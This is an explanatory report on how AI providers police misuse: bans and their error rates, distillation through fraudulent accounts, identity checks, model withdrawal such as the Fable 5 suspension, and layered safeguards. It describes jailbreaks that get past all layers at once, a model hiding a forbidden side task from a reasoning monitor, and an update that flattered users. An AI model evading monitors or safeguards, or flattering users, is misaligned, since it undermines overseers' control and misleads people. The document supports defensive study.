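If half of wrongly banned users appeal and 80 percent of their appeals succeed, the 42,000 reversals imply 105,000 wrongful bans, or 0.9 percent of the total. If only one in 20 of those users appeals, with the same success rate, the reversals imply 1.05 million wrongful bans, or 9.2 percent. Both results are consistent with everything Anthropic has published.

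The ban total also counts accounts rather than people, and one fraudster may have thousands of accounts. If 10 million of the 11.4 million banned accounts were fakes opened in bulk by programs, the 42,000 reversals would be 3 percent of the remaining 1.4 million. That figure would be more relevant than the 0.4 percent to a user who wants to know the risk of losing a real account.

A provider could estimate how often its bans are mistaken by having outside reviewers examine a random sample of them, including those without an appeal, and count bulk-created accounts separately. If the reviewers found 9 mistakes among 1,000 bans, the true error rate would probably lie between 0.4 and 1.7 percent. They would still not know how much misuse the provider had missed, since the sample would include only accounts the provider had caught.

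OpenAI's threat reports count networks of accounts. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) lists over 40 networks disrupted and reported since February 2024. A network can consist of five accounts or five thousand, so this total is not comparable with Anthropic's. OpenAI's reports of June and July 2026 do not state how many accounts it banned, how many users appealed or how many it reinstated.

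### A company locked out by mistake

On 18 April 2026 Anthropic suspended more than 60 accounts belonging to Belo, a Latin American company that runs an app for international transfers and prepaid cards. According to Mint, the notice referred to "a high volume of signals" that violated the usage policy, but did not identify the signals or the violation. Pato Molina, Belo's chief technology officer, complained that the only way to appeal was through a Google form.

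The staff could no longer ask Claude questions, see their conversation histories or use the connections they had built between Claude and their other software. Belo also had access to Google's Gemini, but Molina wrote that switching would mean doing without those histories and integrated processes. A second provider could keep a company working through such a suspension if the company had stored copies of its work elsewhere.

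Molina announced that Anthropic had restored the accounts more than 15 hours after his first post on X had spread widely. He called the suspension apparently a "false positive". In an e-mail, Anthropic said that it had investigated the appeal and apologised for the inconvenience, but it did not publicly explain what had gone wrong.

Molina credited Twitter with getting the accounts back. One case is not enough to tell whether the public complaint sped up the review, but a company without an audience might reasonably worry about waiting longer. Anthropic could have reduced the damage by letting staff read their old conversations during the review, or by suspending only the accounts that produced the signals, if they were few. Neither measure would be suitable if the provider suspected that criminals controlled the whole organisation.

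Belo's suspension presumably adds a few dozen accounts to the 11.4 million in the half-yearly figures. A freelancer's unused account counts the same in those figures as one that a payments company depends on.

### Copying a model through thousands of accounts

Some users expect to lose their accounts and prepare replacements. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude for training their own models. Anthropic attributes over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

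A filter would have treated many of the requests as ordinary. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning, which becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Anthropic says it connected the accounts through network addresses, payment methods and other records, and that in some cases other companies had seen the same actors. Outsiders cannot check the attribution because the records are private.

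Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the developers allegedly used resellers that run large networks of accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned one account, another replaced it.

Banning these accounts can still make copying more expensive. Suppose a replacement account costs c dollars, including the work of setting it up, and lasts for n exchanges. Losing accounts then adds c/n dollars to the cost of each exchange. Anthropic's totals of 16 million exchanges and 24,000 accounts give an average of about 670 exchanges per account. At an invented price of $20 per account, bans would add 3 cents per exchange, or $480,000 in total. If Anthropic caught each account after a tenth as many exchanges, or if an identity check raised the price of a fake account to $200, the added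 cost would be 30 cents per exchange, or about $4.8 million in total. That would deter a small fraudster more than a well-funded developer.

In February, Anthropic announced stricter verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it called the routes that fraudsters used most often. The copying apparently continued. In a later letter to American senators and White House officials, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory of having 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between April and June. Eastland reports in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of 'illicitly' accessing Claude AI model* that Alibaba had no comment. If the accusation is right, this campaign was larger than the earlier three combined, and each account averaged about 1,150 exchanges. The stricter checks may still have stopped other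 campaigns or made this one more expensive.

Even 25,000 accounts would be about 0.2 percent of Anthropic's bans in that half-year, so the total can rise or fall by millions without indicating much about the most determined users.

### How long misuse lasts before a ban

The time between an account's first misuse and its ban is one of the most useful figures a provider could publish, because the user can keep whatever the model wrote before the ban. Providers' 2026 reports contain very little about it.

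OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts, probably run from China, whose users wrote social media posts while posing as other people. One group blamed data centres for raising electricity bills, and the other criticised American tariffs. OpenAI found that most of the posts it identified got little or no visible response. The Cambodian network that WhatsApp helped uncover may have done more harm. Its members' messages suggest that they contacted hundreds of people and that some victims lost thousands of dollars, though OpenAI could not verify the losses.

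| Case | Accounts | Amount of use or number of targets | Published detection time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | No separate count | Over 150,000 exchanges | None |
| Moonshot AI | Hundreds | Over 3.4 million exchanges | None |
| MiniMax | No separate count | Over 13 million exchanges | During the campaign, before MiniMax released the model it was training |
| Operators linked to Alibaba | Almost 25,000 | 28.8 million exchanges | No exact date; the alleged use ran from April to June |
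| Data-centre posts | No count | No count | None |
| Tariff posts | No count | No count | None |
| Cambodian scams | No count | Possibly hundreds of targets | None |

MiniMax is the best example of early detection in the table, but the campaign still collected over 13 million exchanges. Anthropic noticed it while it was running and watched MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Anthropic does not say whether it let some of the campaign continue in order to learn who was responsible, which investigators sometimes have good reason to do.

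For each case, a provider could publish the dates of the first known misuse, the first alert and the ban without revealing to attackers which signal exposed them. The time from first misuse to first alert would measure how quickly the provider detected the misuse, and the time from first alert to ban would measure how quickly it acted.

### What remains after a ban

A ban cannot recall answers that the user has already saved. If a developer has trained a model on 13 million of Claude's answers, closing the developer's accounts does not affect that model. A ban also has no effect on a forged passport or working malware that a user has already made. Only a faster ban helps, and even an immediate one comes after at least one answer.

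Banned users can also return. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that an influence operation, probably Russian, came back after OpenAI had disrupted it. The operators then used ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for other companies' models. After banning the Cambodian scammers, OpenAI took steps to make it harder for them to return, but did not claim to have made it impossible.

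Someone who cannot return to one provider's service can still use another's models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes, in discussing a Chinese influence operator, that people may use different models for different parts of their work. OpenAI also says that China's covert online operations emphasise Chinese open-weight models that the operators run themselves, where no provider can shut them out.

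Companies can partly close the first gap by warning one another. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google share information about attempts to copy their models, and OpenAI passed details of the scam network to industry partners and the authorities. But a warning may also spread a mistake. If two other providers had received Belo's false positive and acted on it without checking, Belo could have lost its alternatives on the same day.

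In the Cambodian case, some conversations mentioned workers' debts, detention and attempts to escape. OpenAI could not determine each person's circumstances, but warned that people who carry out scams may themselves be victims of trafficking. Closing such an account would stop the criminal use of ChatGPT but would not help the user, which is one reason to involve the authorities.

### Checking who users are

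A provider can make it harder for a suspended user to return by requiring more than an e-mail address, such as a phone number, a payment card, proof of employment or a government photo ID. Each requirement makes a new identity harder to create, but the provider can't tell from any of them what the user intends to do.

The simplest checks are easy to evade. OpenAI does not allow access from China, but the operators of both influence campaigns reached ChatGPT through virtual private networks, which make traffic appear to come from somewhere else. An ordinary account also does not establish the user's nationality, which mattered when Anthropic suspended Fable 5 in June 2026. A photograph of a passport is better evidence, but it may be stolen or forged, and a reseller can pay a real person to open an account and hand it over.

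Identity checks also reduce honest people's privacy. A woman might want to ask how to leave a violent husband without his finding out. If the provider stores her passport with the conversation, a data breach could reveal both. Anthropic also handles police and government demands for data, which may cover conversations as well as account records. Given these risks, she might decide not to ask. The provider can reduce the danger by having a separate company check the document and return only a yes or no, but that company then holds the sensitive information.

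Strict checks also exclude legitimate users. A refugee may have no valid document, and an independent security researcher may have no employer who can vouch for her. Someone who is wrongly rejected needs a way to appeal just as much as someone who loses an account. For most uses of a chatbot, such as rewriting a letter or practising Spanish, the benefit of strict checks seems too small to justify these drawbacks. The case for them is stronger where the provider would otherwise block everyone.

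### Trusted access

A trusted-access programme gives approved users help that the provider refuses to others. An applicant states who she is, where she works and why she needs the help. If the provider is satisfied, it relaxes a particular filter for her account. It should keep checking how she uses the account, and withdraw approval when she changes jobs or the work ends.

Anthropic's early limits on access to Mythos 5 worked similarly. Approving users can help when defenders and attackers ask the same question, such as how to exploit a software flaw. In an invented example, 1 in 500 anonymous users who ask it plans an attack, but only 1 in 50,000 approved users does. Blocking the question would turn away 499 legitimate users for each attacker stopped in the anonymous group, and 49,999 in the approved group. A provider could sensibly block the question for anonymous users but answer it for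 approved ones.

The advantage depends on approved users keeping control of their accounts. If a thief takes over one account and sends 1,000 of the 100,000 requests, about 1 in 100 comes from an attacker, five times the anonymous rate. Approved accounts are also more valuable to steal. The routes that Anthropic tightened in February included its programmes for security researchers, so fraudsters already try to get in through programmes meant for legitimate users. The provider needs to limit how much each approved user can do and investigate sudden changes in activity, even at well-known institutions.

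Requiring approval shifts some of the burden of safety to legitimate users. A doctor in a small clinic may not have lawyers to fill in the forms, as a large hospital does. Researchers may have to disclose unpublished plans to a company that competes with them or their partners. A provider that requires approval should publish how many people apply, how long they wait and how many it rejects, broken down by country and type of employer. Without these figures, outsiders cannot tell whether it approves people because they are careful or because they work for large organisations.

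### The records that review depends on

Investigators can review only the activity that the provider recorded. In the influence campaigns, many individual requests were dull office work, such as sorting user names or removing links from a list. OpenAI learned much of what it knew about the campaigns' purpose from work reports that the operators asked ChatGPT to edit. Without stored text, investigators would have had to rely mainly on login and payment records, which can connect accounts but show little about what people used them for.

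OpenAI usually keeps logs for 30 days, which is long enough to find hundreds of similar requests that someone sends in one afternoon but less suitable for finding slow misuse. If a campaign begins on 22 April and the provider notices it on 5 June, investigators can read back only to 6 May and will miss the first two weeks. If a scammer sends one revealing request a week, investigators will find four or five of them in 30 days of logs, compared with 52 in a year of logs.

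A provider can keep different records for different lengths of time. Request counts, payment details and classifier scores take up little space and reveal less than full conversations. They may show that a new account resembles one the provider closed earlier. But a reviewer cannot tell from a classifier's score whether the classifier was right. If the provider has deleted the conversations by the time a user appeals, the reviewer may have to rely on the same classifier that flagged the account.

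Innocent users therefore also benefit from some data retention. When a provider bans someone, it could keep the relevant conversations until the appeal is over and delete everyone else's on the usual schedule. Anthropic lets all banned users delete their accounts, but does not explain on its help page what happens to the evidence afterwards.

Storing logs for longer increases the amount of text that a thief could steal or a government could demand. Keeping the logs in the customer's own cloud, as Anthropic and OpenAI have proposed for some businesses, leaves the text under the customer's control but makes the review depend on the customer. A customer who is misusing the model could try to alter or delete the logs, so the design has to prevent this until the provider's software has searched them.

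### The Cursor cut-off that did not happen

Providers also cut off businesses over contracts and trust, without finding that a particular account broke a rule. In August 2026, SpaceX bought Cursor, a programming tool that offers models from several companies. On 28 August, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor and proposed 12 November as the cut-off date.

OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it could not be confident SpaceX would follow its terms of service. It said that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk bought it, and that Musk had admitted under oath that his company xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. Twitter and xAI are now part of SpaceX. OpenAI's contract with Cursor allowed it to cancel for a limited time after a change of ownership. OpenAI did not accuse Cursor's team of misuse.

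The notice period was 76 days, the longest that the contract allowed. This gave developers time to prepare, which Belo's staff did not have. It also made the cut-off less effective as a safeguard, because SpaceX could keep using the existing models through Cursor during that period, while OpenAI withheld only its future models.

The cut-off would not have kept Cursor's users away from OpenAI either. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) explains that they could have entered their own OpenAI keys, although some functions, including autocomplete, would not have worked with them. They could also have installed OpenAI's programming extension. A co-founder of Cursor put OpenAI's share of Cursor's model traffic at only about 5 percent. Most users would have been inconvenienced and perhaps have had to pay a second bill.

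OpenAI did not go through with the cut-off. On 12 November it extended access without setting a new deadline, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December the companies announced a new agreement that keeps OpenAI's models in the product, which SpaceX had by then renamed Grok Build. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the agreement also gives more developers and businesses access to OpenAI's Astra models.

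OpenAI says the agreement includes stronger protections for its models and their answers. The threat of a cut-off may have helped obtain them, but OpenAI has not explained why it changed its mind, and it also had commercial reasons to stay in a popular product. Neither company has described the protections in enough detail for outsiders to judge whether they would prevent the misuse OpenAI feared in August.

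## Withdrawing a model from every user

Banning accounts does little good when the fault lies in the model or its safeguards, because other users may find the same fault. The provider can instead withdraw the model from everyone. This is much easier than recalling a car because users have no copies to return. But leading models also run in other companies' clouds, and thousands of businesses may depend on a model by the time someone discovers a problem.

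### How a provider switches a model off

The provider first stops accepting new requests for the model. Each request specifies which model should answer it, so the servers can reject those for the withdrawn model. The provider must do this before ending the running jobs, because many apps automatically resend failed requests and would start the jobs again.

The provider then ends the jobs that are already running. An ordinary chat answer takes a minute or so, but AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, advertised Fable 5 as able to work for extended periods without intervention. Stopping such a job can leave it half done. If a clinic asks the model to move 2,000 appointments to a new calendar and the provider stops it after 1,100, the staff have two incomplete calendars and must work out which patients are in which. A provider can give jobs a few minutes to save their progress, unless it is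 worried about what they might do in that time. Programs that the model has started on other machines may keep running after the model stops.

The next step is to free the computers that ran the model. A large model's weights fill the memory of many specialised chips, which the provider usually needs for the replacement model. In a hypothetical service, the withdrawn model handled 30 percent of requests, and its replacement handled the other 70 percent at 80 percent of its capacity. If all the traffic moves at once, the replacement can serve only 87.5 of every 100 requests until the provider has loaded it onto the freed chips.

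Withdrawing a model from other companies' clouds takes separate action. Customers could use Fable 5 through AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry as well as Anthropic's own services. When Anthropic withdrew the model, it asked AWS to revoke access for all users in all regions, according to Reuters' *AWS- Anthropic Has Asked Us To Revoke Access To Claude Fable 5*.

Finally, the provider moves users to another model. Someone rewriting a letter may hardly notice, but a company that has tailored its instructions to one model must retest them on the next. The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5* (2026) reports that running sessions began to fail and that new requests "quietly fell back" to another model. An app developer who does not know about such a switch may look for the cause of worse answers in their own software.

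How completely a provider shuts down a model depends on whether it expects to bring the model back. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) distinguishes four kinds of shutdown: removing a model from the market, cutting the power to the machines that run it, destroying it together with its data, and barring its return until independent reviewers approve. A provider that only removes the model from the market can keep the weights and load them again later, but someone could steal them.

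### Steps short of a shutdown

*Deployment corrections* also sorts a provider's options into five groups, with shutdown as the last. The other four restrict who may use a model, how much they may use it, what it can do, and what they may use it for. O'Brien, Ee and Williams expected providers to hesitate before a full shutdown, and wanted milder measures ready so that a provider could act early, as a precaution.

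| Step | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Approved users only | The provider keeps a list and rejects everyone else | On 26 June 2026 Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations with the government's approval |
| Rate limit | The provider caps use over a period | In July 2026 several paid Claude plans included Fable 5 for only half of their weekly allowance |
| Disabling a feature | The model stays available but loses one function | In January 2026 X said it had stopped Grok, xAI's chatbot, from editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing |
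| Returning to an earlier version | The servers send requests to the previous version | In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the updated model flattered its users |

A usage cap can be a safety measure, although Anthropic did not present its cap on Fable 5 as one. In a hypothetical scenario from O'Brien, Ee and Williams, a company raises the number of prompts that customers may send per hour. Some customers had built agents, programs in which a model works through a long task by prompting itself, but the old limit stalled them a few minutes into every hour. The agents now work well, and someone uses them to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers such as emergency services. At 50 prompts an hour, an agent that needs 3,000 prompts would take 60 hours, which gives investigators time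 to find it. However, an attacker with 20 accounts could divide the work and finish in three hours.

Rolling back to an earlier version helps only if that version lacks the fault. OpenAI's rollback worked because the update had introduced the flattery. If a provider can't tell whether an earlier version has the same fault, *Deployment corrections* allows for withdrawing that version too.

Restrictions on what customers may do with a model depend largely on contracts. In early 2026 Anthropic wanted its contract with the Pentagon to rule out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon insisted on "any lawful purpose". *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the Trump administration responded by ordering federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and labelling the company a supply-chain risk. The dispute was still in court when Anthropic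 released Fable 5.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released both models on 9 June 2026. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had informed the government of the planned release of Fable 5 several times and that nobody had objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors and a seller of its models, told Anthropic that week about its technique for getting Fable 5 to identify software flaws. On Thursday Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. Herrera and Nolan report that the officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and that he did so the same day. Jassy also told Bessent he was concerned about the cyber abilities of every leading developer's models. At least five other companies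 called officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios.

The two sides disagree about what happened on Friday 12 June. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Washington time and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a "national security threat" without giving details. An official said the administration had already spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* quotes another official, who described the eventual order as a last resort after "begging them for hours to work with us".

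At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* quotes its main demand, that Anthropic get a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

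The order applied inside the United States because of a rule on "deemed exports". As the law firm Steptoe explains, giving a foreign national in the United States access to controlled technology counts as exporting it to that person's home country. A French engineer at Anthropic's San Francisco office therefore needed a licence, just as a customer in Paris did.

Anthropic cut off Americans, which Lutnick had not ordered, because his order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Blocking foreign network addresses would not have been enough, since many foreign nationals live in the United States. Anthropic could not simply have kept serving American companies either, because they employ foreign nationals.

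Users lost access by about 10 p.m. AWS announced the withdrawal on its platform at 9:26 p.m. Washington time, about four hours after the letter arrived, according to Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), a copy of AWS's status notices. Anthropic's other models kept running.

Senior technical staff from Anthropic went to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday the talks had stalled. On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations. On 30 June, after Anthropic had retrained a classifier to block Amazon's technique, the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models. According to Lutnick's letter announcing the decision, quoted in Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models and deal with them, work with the government on standards and on the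 release of future models, and report malicious activity.

Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July. Customers of AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft got it back soon afterwards, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. The model had been available for about three days and offline for more than eighteen.

### Two accounts of the flaw

David Sacks, a White House technology adviser, gave the government's side in a post on X. He wrote that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused officials' request to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Tom's Hardware, Sacks said the partner had bypassed the safeguards separating the consumer model from the unrestricted cyber abilities of Mythos 5. Anthropic itself had called those abilities too dangerous for general release, so officials had some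 reason to take any gap in the safeguards seriously. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that there would have been no order if Anthropic had paused access or started working on a fix.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a much smaller problem, a technique that essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, this found a few minor flaws that were already known. The company said the government had given it only verbal evidence and that no tester had found a universal jailbreak.

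Anthropic later found that weaker models such as Claude Opus 4.8 could identify the same flaws. Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked what any defender would ask. She thought the government's response was "way out of line" with the findings.

The public evidence supports Anthropic on what Amazon extracted, but less strongly on what a more persistent person could have extracted with the same technique. To find out, testers would have to try the technique on tasks that Mythos 5 can do and older models cannot. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability that older models lack, but does not say how hard anyone tried to extend it. Anthropic also reports that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI, examined the safeguards before and after the repair and found both versions extraordinarily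 strong.

Officials may have known more than they published. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, cites a Semafor report that the government suspected a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Semafor could not establish the basis for the suspicion, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with it.

Shutting down a model prevents only the harm that attackers could not do with the models still available. Suspending Fable 5 protected people only if the bypass could have given someone abilities that those models lacked. If Opus 4.8 can find the same flaws, moving everyone to it left that ability available to the public.

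The two sides had no common measure of how bad a jailbreak is, which was part of the trouble. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion. But it might score high on ease of discovery, since asking a model to fix flaws in code is an obvious thing to try. Companies and officials would still have to agree on the score at which a provider should withdraw a model.

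### What a shutdown cannot reach

A provider can withdraw a dangerous model only after someone has noticed the danger. OpenAI traced the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, to its own agents about a week after the attack ended. The warning about Fable 5 came within days, but from another company's researchers. Anthropic has since announced a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), which builds on the scheme from *Deployment corrections*, recommends continuous logging and thresholds for action that the developer sets in advance. Without such thresholds, people have to argue about whether a problem is serious enough to act on while the model keeps running.

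After a shutdown, as after a ban, users keep everything the model has already produced for them. If someone had used Fable 5 to find flaws in a bank's software on 10 June, the bank would still have had to fix those flaws to protect itself after the shutdown on 12 June.

A provider cannot withdraw stolen weights, just as it cannot withdraw published ones, because the thief's copy still works even if the provider destroys its own. O'Brien, Ee and Williams left open-weight models out of their framework because the restrictions would be largely unenforceable. Withdrawing the hosted version after a theft may even help the thief, who keeps a tool that defenders have lost. O'Brien, Ee and Williams also advise developers to be careful about which cloud partners can access the weights, partly because each partner that holds a copy adds a place from which someone might steal it.

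Another of their invented scenarios shows how a leak at one company could force a shutdown at another. Outsiders get hold of the weights of one developer's best model and use it to devise attacks on the filters of a second developer's hosted model. The second developer can't repair the filters fast enough. It considers limiting access to approved customers, but decides that people with the leaked model could break into those customers' accounts. It therefore withdraws its model from everyone, obtains a copy of the leaked model and trains its defences against that copy.

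Much of the harm from withdrawing a model falls on the people who rely on it. O'Brien, Ee and Williams cited two early withdrawals: Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which lasted 16 hours and had begun to write abusive messages, and Meta's scientific model Galactica, which lasted three days and invented facts. Few products had come to depend on either model, and O'Brien, Ee and Williams feared that companies would be more hesitant to withdraw models once other businesses had built them into their software. Fable 5 also lasted about three days, but Nolan reports that Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using it. Companies can very quickly come to depend on a new version of a model they already use, because they have little to change before adopting it.

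Some of those users were protecting other people. A group of security experts led by Alex Stamos urged the administration to lift the controls, arguing in an open letter that the order had taken the best models away from defenders without a real risk to justify it. A provider can limit such harm by arranging replacements in advance. *Deployment corrections* recommends moving safety-critical customers first, to a less capable system or to human staff. Steptoe advises customers not to let anything critical depend on a single model.

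### Who else can withdraw a model

A cloud company that runs a model on its own machines can disable it there, as AWS did at Anthropic's request. Whether it may do so against the developer's wishes depends on their contract. The model would still be available from the developer and other clouds. Withdrawing it from every user requires every host to act, so O'Brien, Ee and Williams want developers to agree on procedures with computing providers and other partners before an emergency.

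In June, the US government used export controls to stop access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use, which Nolan describes as the first such case. Its authority to do so is uncertain. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the government's letter relied on powers never designed for publicly accessible AI systems and was on "very shaky legal ground". Anthropic complied and negotiated rather than wait for a court ruling. It accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence.

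Officials can also restrict a model without a formal order. That same month, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its forthcoming GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. OpenAI did so but said such a process should not become the long-term default (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). An official told Axios that any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration before release.

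Since 2 August 2026, Article 93 of the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model. The Commission may first open a structured dialogue with the provider and, if the provider offers another way to reduce the risk, can make that offer binding. A provider that ignores a request can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

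The Commission's power covers the European market, so the provider would have to establish its users' location rather than their nationality. It could estimate this from network addresses and billing details, and keep serving users elsewhere. Some users in Europe would still reach the model through a virtual private network.

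## Checking what the layers achieve together

A provider can measure how often each layer misses a harmful request, but the public is at risk only when every layer misses the same request. Multiplying the separate miss rates usually gives a far too low estimate of how often that happens.

Suppose refusal training misses 10 percent of harmful attempts, a classifier misses 5 percent and account review misses 20 percent. If the failures are independent, so that a miss by one layer does not make a miss by another more likely, the share that gets past all three is

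0.10 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.001

or 0.1 percent. Now suppose that 2 percent of attempts are of a kind that all three layers miss, and that the original rates hold for the rest. The share becomes

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001 ≈ 0.021

or about 2.1 percent, some twenty times as many.

Someone who knows only the three separate rates can infer very little about the combined rate. It could be zero, if some layer always catches what the others miss, or 5 percent, if everything that gets past the classifier also gets past the other two.

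Adding a mediocre layer can reduce the total miss rate more than improving a good one, if the new layer fails for different reasons. If the provider halves the misses of account review on ordinary attempts, the total falls only from 2.10 to 2.05 percent. If it instead adds a fourth layer that misses half of all attempts, including half of the shared kind, the total falls to 1.05 percent.

The 2.1 percent figure also holds only if attackers choose their methods in the same proportions as the testers did. Someone who discovers the kind of method that all the layers miss can use it every time, and the layers will then stop none of his attempts.

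Layers that work differently catch more attackers, but they can also interrupt more honest users. If the three layers wrongly stop 1, 0.5 and 0.2 percent of harmless requests and their errors are independent, together they stop about 1.7 percent. If their errors overlap as much as possible, the total is only 1 percent.

### Why layers fail together

Suppose a fraudster asks for sample scam e-mails and says they are for a bank's staff training course. The model writes them because its refusal training included many legitimate requests from teachers. The classifier passes them because it learned from similar examples. A reviewer who later opens the account finds what looks like a trainer's work, so the same cover story gets past all three layers.

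Layers can also share a weakness because one language model wrote the training examples for all of them, or because they enforce the same incomplete written policy. A classifier and a model that both saw little Tamil in training may both misread a request in Tamil.

A single jailbreak can work on a wide range of requests. dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cybersecurity query OpenAI had supplied, including in long tasks where the model used tools.

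To measure shared failures, a provider can send the same attacks to every layer and log whether each one would have blocked them, without blocking anything. If the layers fail independently at the rates above, all three should miss about 10 of 10,000 attacks. If testers count 210, the failures are not independent, and testers can read those 210 attacks to find out what they have in common. Account review is the hardest layer to include, because testers must build a realistic history for each account.

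### OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, was the first model the company rated Critical in cybersecurity. The rating means that, with the right tools, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 difficult hacking challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A safeguard failure could therefore do more damage than before, even if failures became no more common.

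OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists refusal training, classifiers, and later detection and disruption as the layers against misuse. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also describes a monitor for misbehaviour by the model itself.

| Part | What it should stop | What it examines |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Forbidden requests, including disguised ones | The conversation |
| Classifiers | Harmful answers that the model would otherwise give | The conversation and the model's internal activity |
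| Misalignment monitor | Actions that the user did not authorise | The model's written reasoning, its actions and the conversation |
| Account review | Repeated or escalating misuse | The account's behaviour over time |

If OpenAI's first-stage subject check flags a message, a slower model compares the answer with a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. For some higher-risk uses, a classifier that reads the model's internal activity can also pause the answer for a separate check.

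Account review can lead to a ban, but OpenAI can also move a suspicious account to stricter rules. Astra's training included these rules, under which the model refuses most dual-use cybersecurity requests that it would normally answer.

OpenAI trained the model's biology refusals separately from the classifiers to "decorrelate" them, or make them less likely to fail on the same requests. The system card reports results for the two layers separately, so outsiders cannot tell how often both still fail together.

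Other parts of the system still depend on one another. The misalignment monitor reads reasoning that Astra writes, and OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes hide a forbidden side task from a monitor that had access only to this reasoning. A sensitive monitor that also had access to the model's actions detected nearly every case.

Approval for trusted access also relaxes several restrictions at once. In OpenAI's tests under the standard safeguards, Astra completed 2.4 percent of requests to write demonstrations of software exploits. Under Daybreak Blue, the setting for approved defenders, it completed 92 percent. A thief who took over an approved account would get the same relaxed restrictions. OpenAI keeps monitoring these accounts and requires individual members to turn on extra security.

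### What the tests of Astra found

OpenAI first tested Astra without its classifiers. It refused 91.5 percent of a fixed set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. On the most severe biology jailbreaks, Astra refused 98.2 percent and Sol 10.3 percent. Automated attackers had written these prompts to fool earlier OpenAI models, which partly explains the older model's low scores. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, so Astra had not simply learned to recognise one attacker's style.

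OpenAI then attacked the model and its safeguards together. Known cybersecurity jailbreaks, and systematic variations of them, produced no successful exploits on a standard test, but searches for new methods found jailbreaks that obtained help with developing exploits. In each case, the layers that act during a conversation failed together. OpenAI says it has added protections against these jailbreaks and is still testing those protections.

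Four private red-teaming organisations also attacked the complete system. Unlike ordinary attackers, they could see which stage had blocked an attempt. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. To qualify, a jailbreak had to obtain forbidden help, and OpenAI also considered how far it weakened the model's abilities. Jailbreaks that fell short of these criteria may have gone uncounted. OpenAI does not name the organisations or say how many hours they spent.

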